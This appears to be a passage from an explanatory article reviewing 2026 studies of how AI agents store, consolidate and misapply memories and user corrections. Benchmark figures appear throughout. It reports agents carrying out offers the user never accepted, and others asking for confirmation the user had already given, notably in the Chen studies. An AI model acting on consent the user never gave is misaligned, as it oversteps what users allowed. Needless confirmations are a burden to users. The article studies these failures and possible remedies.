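Storing a condition helps only if the memory itself is right. PLACE, the system in *Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026), therefore adds two sets of rules to an existing memory system, with write rules for what enters memory and use rules for what the agent may use. When a fact changes, the write rules update the stored record and read it back to check that it changed. When a question arrives, the use rules check each record's subject, scope and date, and show the model only the records that apply. If the user said that Lee had taken over travel claims, the write rules would replace Dana's name with Lee's. For a supplier's invoice, the use rules would hide the travel note so that the model couldn't misapply it.

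The researchers tested each set of rules alone and together, on a memory system based on Mem0. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Rules in use | Accuracy of stored memory | Answers changed by irrelevant history | Answer score | Memory, access and answer all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.8% | 7.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Write rules | 100% | 12.5% | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Use rules | 48.8% | 0% | 65.3% | 0% |
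| Both | 100% | 0% | 71.3% | 66.7% |

The use rules couldn't repair a memory that was already wrong. With the write rules alone, irrelevant records influenced six of the 48 answers tested (12.5%). Using both sets of rules gave the best result on the strictest measure, but adding the use rules to the write rules lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer score by eight points. The same change raised the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's average score by almost four points, so the drop may depend on the model.

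PLACE's perfect memory scores are limited evidence of how well it would work in practice. Hu and colleagues gave it a trusted interpretation of each update and question, including the scope, and fixed rules handled everything after that. With a real user, the software would first have to work out that "Send it to Dana, not Lee" referred only to travel. The test also used a single history of 302 turns.

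### The cost of asking first

When an agent isn't sure whether a correction applies, it can ask. This avoids some mistakes, but a user who has already explained the rule will find the question needless. Chen and colleagues found that turning memory on for Qwen3.8-Flash in Hermes reduced needless requests for confirmation by 24 percentage points, but increased the share of ignored offers that the agent carried out by 14 points. DeepSeek-Flash was far more cautious. Even with memory on, it asked for needless confirmation 68% of the time in Hermes and 89% in OpenJarvis.

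Chen and colleagues then built a remedy called Grounding Layer. After each session, a model updates a ledger of arrangements that records who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it, its scope and the supporting dialogue. Before the agent takes a consequential action, the software checks the ledger and the original conversation. It can block the action and make the agent ask first.

Across ten combinations of model and memory, Grounding Layer cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 22–57% to 8–13%. The researchers also tested agents on pairs of cases in which the user accepted an offer in one and ignored the same offer in the other. The share of pairs in which agents carried out the accepted offer and asked about the ignored one rose from 6–21% to 36–56%, so they weren't simply asking every time. Agents still got at least one case wrong in 44–64% of pairs, and since unauthorised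 actions had become fairly rare, many of these errors were probably needless questions. The checks also require extra model calls before consequential actions.

Real conversations make this harder because users seldom state their agreement. Chen and colleagues examined 395 assistant proposals from a public collection of chats. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them and accepted another 2% with limits. In 41% of cases, they simply carried on with the proposed activity. An agent that treats carrying on as no agreement will ask many needless questions, but one that treats it as a standing rule may apply consent for one action to every later one.

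## Do agents become more reliable as their memory grows?

Agents don't automatically become more reliable as their memory grows. In several tests from 2026, agents that kept turning their experience into written lessons improved at first and then got worse, some ending with a lower success rate than they had without memory. Stores of raw episodes held up better, and one system kept its lessons useful over 400 programming tasks by deleting those that newer experience had replaced. These tests report average success rather than pass^k, so they don't show directly whether a growing memory makes an agent more consistent on any one task.

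### How an error can outlive the rule that caused it

An agent that learns on the job repeats a loop. It retrieves memories, uses them to do a task, stores the run, and draws new lessons from its stored runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe this loop with two stores. In slightly simplified notation, $M_k$ contains the runs stored before task $k$, and $S_k$ contains the written lessons. For the task $x_k$, the agent retrieves material $m_k$ from both stores and produces the trajectory $\tau_k$:

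$$m_k = R(x_k,\, M_k \cup S_k), \qquad \tau_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_k, m_k)$$

The software then updates both stores:

$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(x_k, \tau_k, y_k)\}, \qquad S_{k+1} = U\big(S_k, \phi(H)\big) \ \text{ with } H \subseteq M_{k+1}$$

Here $y_k$ is the outcome of the run, and $H$ is the set of stored runs that the model reads when it writes new lessons. The function $\phi$ is the writing step, and $U$ determines which lessons to add, change or delete.

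Suppose an expense agent has filed only dollar receipts and writes the lesson "leave the currency field alone". The lesson leads it to file a hotel bill in euros as dollars, and the expense program accepts the claim. Later the user finds the lesson $s$ and deletes it. The stores change as follows:

$$S^{+} = S^{-} \setminus \{s\}, \qquad M^{+} = M^{-}$$

The lesson is gone, but the hotel run is still in $M$ and looks like a success. When the model next draws lessons from its runs, it can read the hotel run and write the same bad rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. It differs from the error propagation that Xiong and colleagues studied, in which an agent copies a faulty run directly instead of deriving a rule from it.

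The probability that an error returns in one update is at least $q\,\alpha\,\eta$. Here $q$ is the probability that the model reads a run in which a bad lesson was in the prompt. If it does, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new lesson is also bad, and $\eta$ is the probability that the software then saves it. With made-up values of 30%, 50% and 80%, the product is 12%. If those rates stayed constant and updates were independent, the probability of the error returning at least once in 20 updates would be about 92%. Deleting a rule together with the runs it influenced would lower $q$, and checking new lessons before saving them would lower $\eta$.

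### Lessons that help at first and then hurt

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured what happens when a model repeatedly consolidates its experience. They mostly used experience that should help, such as expert runs and correct solutions, so that bad input could not explain a decline.

In WebShop, the simulated store, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory succeeded on 64% of 50 held-out tasks after learning from 8 examples, but on 20% after learning from 128, the same as without memory. The raw runs remained useful as their number grew. In one WebShop memory, a single workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and its success rate rose when the researchers removed that workflow. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked near step 20 and then declined until the test ended at step 100.

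Zhang and colleagues tested memory on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. It then solved 18 of the 19 when it had consolidated all the solutions in one pass, but only 10 when it had updated its memory after each puzzle for ten rounds.

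The paper gives inconsistent figures for this result. The failure rate is 54% in the abstract and 46% in the introduction. Figure 2 plots GPT-5.4 at 52.6% correct, which matches the appendix's count of 10 out of 19.

The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Success averaged 70.0% with one-pass memory and 55.8% with memory updated after each puzzle, so the gap shrank from 42 points to 14. Some of the original fall from 100% may also come from the choice of puzzles, because puzzles that a model has just solved will include some that it solved by luck.

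A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a better idea of the size of the decline:

| GPT-5.4, ten runs | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After the first round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After the tenth round | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The researchers chose these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved each in at least half of its runs without memory, so the 33 out of 33 was guaranteed. This selection makes memory look worse than it should when compared with no memory. But it doesn't bias the comparison between the first and tenth rounds, where average success still fell by almost 17 points.

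### Giving the agent control of its own memory

A fixed procedure for writing lessons might be clumsier than a capable agent that can manage its notes as it likes. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a general coding agent, OpenCode, full control to read, revise and delete its memory. They ran it with four models and tested each on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
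| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models declined after their peak, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting level, by 8 points. GLM 5.2 ended where it began, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved five fewer puzzles than they had without memory.

The fall from the peak probably overstates the decline. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle, or two points, above its start. The peak is also the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to be inflated by luck. The same problem affects a further test of seven published memory systems, in which the drop from the peak ranged from 0 to 50 points. Every system declined in at least one setting, but a system whose true performance never changed would usually show some drop from its peak too.

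Zhang and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that the prompt had become too long. When they padded the prompt with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. They also used an automatic method to improve the prompt for an agent whose memory had already deteriorated. This raised its success rate from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the best prompt included instructions to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with the examples.

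### Why repeated consolidation spoils lessons

One cause is that the model groups the wrong experiences together. The main experiments used six types of puzzle. When the model had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it routinely merged different types into one lesson. It could tell the types apart when it was free to keep raw examples, but its store didn't include all six until after 71 steps and 568 puzzles. An expense agent might similarly combine receipts and refunds because both come from the same taxi firm.

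Lessons can also lose the conditions that limited them. For example, merging lessons could shorten "convert hotel bills to dollars if the office pays in dollars" to "convert hotel bills to dollars". Zhang and colleagues compared two agents on a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. One wrote fresh lessons for each task, while the other kept merging lessons from all the tasks so far and scored 203 points lower in total. A model that reviewed both memories found about five times as many over-general entries in the merged one, and about 20 times as many useless ones.

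The third problem, overfitting, occurs when the agent's experience is too uniform. After repeatedly consolidating its experience with one type of puzzle, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A company that tested its expense agent only on last month's receipts would miss this failure.

To find out which part of the update harms performance, the researchers limited how GPT-5.4 could update its memory after each puzzle. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

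| What the model could do with its memory | Success after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting gave the worst result, although it trailed the next-worst method by 7 points, which is about the normal variation between runs. Deleting bad lessons helped. Hiding the old lessons from the model helped more, probably because early mistakes could no longer influence later lessons. But a model that can't see its old lessons can't avoid duplicating them. In a related test with eight puzzles per update, hiding them produced nearly five times as many entries, and the memory eventually became too long to fit in the prompt. Even the best method of writing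 lessons did worse than keeping the solutions, because even the first summary leaves something out.

Success after 400 puzzles was also higher when the model rewrote its lessons less often, at 59.0% with an update every 32 puzzles and 43.2% with an update after every puzzle. The decline wasn't universal. With an update every eight puzzles, success rose from 38.4% after 100 puzzles to 52.6% after 200, then fell to 47.8%.

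### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang and colleagues try to keep the benefit of lessons without storing them. Their method, Anti-Persistence, stores only past runs and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent either reads similar runs directly or has the model use them to write guidance on useful actions, overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. The software chooses among these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks, and deletes any guidance when the task ends.

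The researchers tested this with three models on three benchmarks. Each agent went through ten rounds of practice, and the researchers froze its memory after each round to test it on held-out tasks. The table compares Anti-Persistence with the best of seven alternatives in each case, after the tenth round:

| Anti-Persistence vs best alternative | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
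| Llama-4-Scout | 54.7% vs 46.7% | 46.3% vs 45.3% | 30.6% vs 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 96.0% vs 88.0% | 54.0% vs 50.7% | 52.6% vs 43.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3% vs 98.0% | 53.3% vs 51.3% | 54.1% vs 56.3% |

It came first in seven of the nine cases. With Gemma on ALFWorld, it did slightly worse than Reflexion, an older method in which the agent stores comments on its own attempts. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, it did worse than an agent that stored both runs and lessons, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

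Average success across all nine cases was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored runs alone, 49.0% with stored lessons alone and 49.3% with both runs and lessons. Adding lessons to the runs lowered success in seven cases, which is the best support for the paper's title. Both exceptions used Gemma, so stored lessons may do less harm when a stronger model writes and reads them.

In the most direct test, discarding the guidance worked better than saving it for later tasks in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. When GPT-5.5 vetted each lesson before it was saved, an agent that relied only on stored lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But adding the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

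These results don't prove that error reproduction is the reason, because guidance written for one task may simply fit that task better. To test for error reproduction more directly, the researchers labelled a lesson as bad if agents succeeded at least 5 points less often when they retrieved it. They then traced which earlier lessons had been in the prompt during the runs that produced each new lesson. In most of six settings, new lessons were more likely to be bad when a bad lesson had been in the prompt, by up to 55 percentage points.

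This evidence is only a correlation. Hard tasks could make both the parent and the new lesson look bad, even if neither contained an error. The paper also gives no group sizes, so readers can't tell how much of the difference might be chance. In a separate experiment on 30 AppWorld tasks, success was 23% without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. This experiment measures the immediate effect of a bad rule, but not whether the rule comes back after someone deletes it.

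### Lessons that kept helping

*Hippo* (Song, Wu et al., 2026) makes the strongest case for accumulated lessons. Its system attempts each training task eight times, and a model judges every attempt. If any attempt failed, or succeeded for the wrong reasons, the model compares the attempts and writes a lesson that includes when to use it. It then checks the lesson against similar ones in memory, where it can add or delete entries but not edit them.

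Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a long series of programming tasks and tested it at intervals on the first 50 tasks and on 50 others it had never attempted. After 400 tasks, its success rate with the memory system Hippo was 86% on the early tasks and 82% on the unseen ones. With the best competing memory system, it was more than 20 points lower on both. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank improved the model's success rate at first, but later it did worse with them than with no memory. By then, Hippo had 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank.

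Hippo's results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues on how to update a memory. On WebArena, the success rate was 72.9% when the system could add and delete entries, 70.1% when it could only add them, and 54.6% when it could also rewrite them. Without memory, it was 64.2%. Never deleting entries seems to do more harm over time. After 400 programming tasks, the version that could only add entries was 14 points behind the full system on early tasks and 16 points behind on unseen ones.

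Gains may be smaller in an office. The programming test used only one order of tasks, and some of the WebArena tasks are near-copies of each other. One lesson about adding members to a software project raised the number of successes on four similar tasks from zero to eight in eight attempts. Hippo also needs several attempts at the same task, which an office agent can rarely make.

Retrying helps even without learning. On four of the WebArena sites, the agent without memory solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries, slightly more than Hippo's average of 71.8% per attempt. But retrying helps only if someone can identify the successful attempt, whereas a lesson can help the agent on its first attempt at later tasks.

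Memory also helped in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which gives agents series of related problems in areas such as sales forecasting and database searches. The study compared each system with a version of itself that started fresh on every problem. All 12 systems improved with experience, by 6% to 25% of the maximum possible gain. With GPT-5.4, the improvement was 20.1% with the full history and 20.2% with Mem0, but only 7.8% with notes that the model kept updating. The series had at most 90 problems, so they may have ended before any long-term decline. Agents also had trouble abandoning early mistakes, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

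Much longer use doesn't always lead to collapse. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, ran agents through 5,000 tasks in a simulated crafting world. Agents with three types of size-limited memory showed no sudden failure with either of two models. A fourth type put its entire, growing store into the prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini, that agent's success rate fell to zero between tasks 2,000 and 2,250, as the stored text passed the model's limit of 272,000 tokens. Before that, it had succeeded on only 4% to 8% of test tasks. The study tested each type of memory on only one order of tasks per model, so it could have missed a gradual decline.

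Gupta and colleagues also looked for early warning signs in 805 saved memories from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The average similarity between entries did not reliably rise before success fell, as it would if memories failed because their entries became too similar to tell apart. More detailed measures did not consistently predict failure better than the number of entries did. For now, a user would learn more by regularly retesting the agent on a fixed set of tasks.

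### Keeping the evidence while the history grows

The safest simple policy is to keep raw records of past runs, but a prompt can hold only a limited number of them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that long histories bury the relevant details, slow the model down and weaken its attention. Zhang and colleagues also accept that agents will eventually need to compress their experience.

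Keeping fewer runs is one alternative to rewriting them. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with a full set of past runs, each shortened separately. It succeeded on 89.0% with only 64 of these runs and on 76.8% with 16. Three systems that turned the same experience into lessons scored between 57.1% and 75.3%. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest with a system that maintains a list of lessons. A sample of runs is therefore a strong option for familiar types of task, but these tests don't show that it is best for a new type of workflow.

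Each remedy gives something up:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep raw runs | Preserves details and exceptions | Needs more storage and a good search, and faulty runs remain |
| Consolidate rarely, in large batches | Gives the model more cases to compare | New lessons arrive late |
| Add lessons without rewriting | Leaves sound lessons intact | Duplicates and outdated rules pile up |
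| Add and delete lessons | Keeps the memory small | A wrong deletion loses a good rule |
| Write guidance for one task only | Bad guidance can't be retrieved later | The model repeats the work, and the runs can still carry errors |

An agent could combine these remedies. It could store records of its runs outside the prompt, retrieve a few when it needs them, and write lessons only after it has many runs of one type. Each lesson could state when it applies and link to the runs it came from. The software could also record which lessons the agent used in each run, so that a user who deletes the currency rule could find the hotel claim it had affected. None of these studies tested the whole combination.

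### What this means for users' corrections

In these studies, agents mostly store their own experience, so applying the results to users' corrections is an inference. A correction such as "send it to Dana, not Lee" is short and explicit, so the software can save the exact words without asking a model to work out a lesson, which should avoid some of the damage. But if a model later merges the correction with other notes, it could drop the limits on where the correction applies. One of the agents that Chen and colleagues audited nearly always lost such limits, even without repeated consolidation.

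Under the update equations, an agent could also relearn a rule that the user has corrected. Suppose the agent sent 30 accepted claims to Lee before the user corrected it. Saving the new rule changes $S$ but leaves those 30 runs in $M$. If the model later consolidates all its runs, it could infer that claims normally go to Lee and restore the old rule. Marking the earlier runs as outdated, or giving the user's words priority over lessons the model inferred, might prevent this.

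Existing tests don't show whether corrections remain effective over hundreds of tasks. Zhou and colleagues froze TellOnce's memory before testing it on new tasks, so their main results can't show a gradual decline as memory grows. *MemoryBench* (2025) found that current memory systems make poor use of accumulated feedback, but a language model simulated the users. *Reglos* (2026) describes a personal memory agent whose planned next step is to learn from the memories that users correct or delete.

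*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to professional work. It has 120 series of five linked assignments, written by specialists, and agents keep their memory from one series to the next. After a failed submission, the agent learns which category of requirement it missed and can try once more. The feedback and second attempt raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software, and the best system completed 47.7% of assignments. The gain includes the benefit of a second attempt, so it doesn't show how much the agents remembered from the feedback.

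*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) provides a rare record of months of real software development. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three sessions in a row, although the relevant design documents were in the prompt each time.
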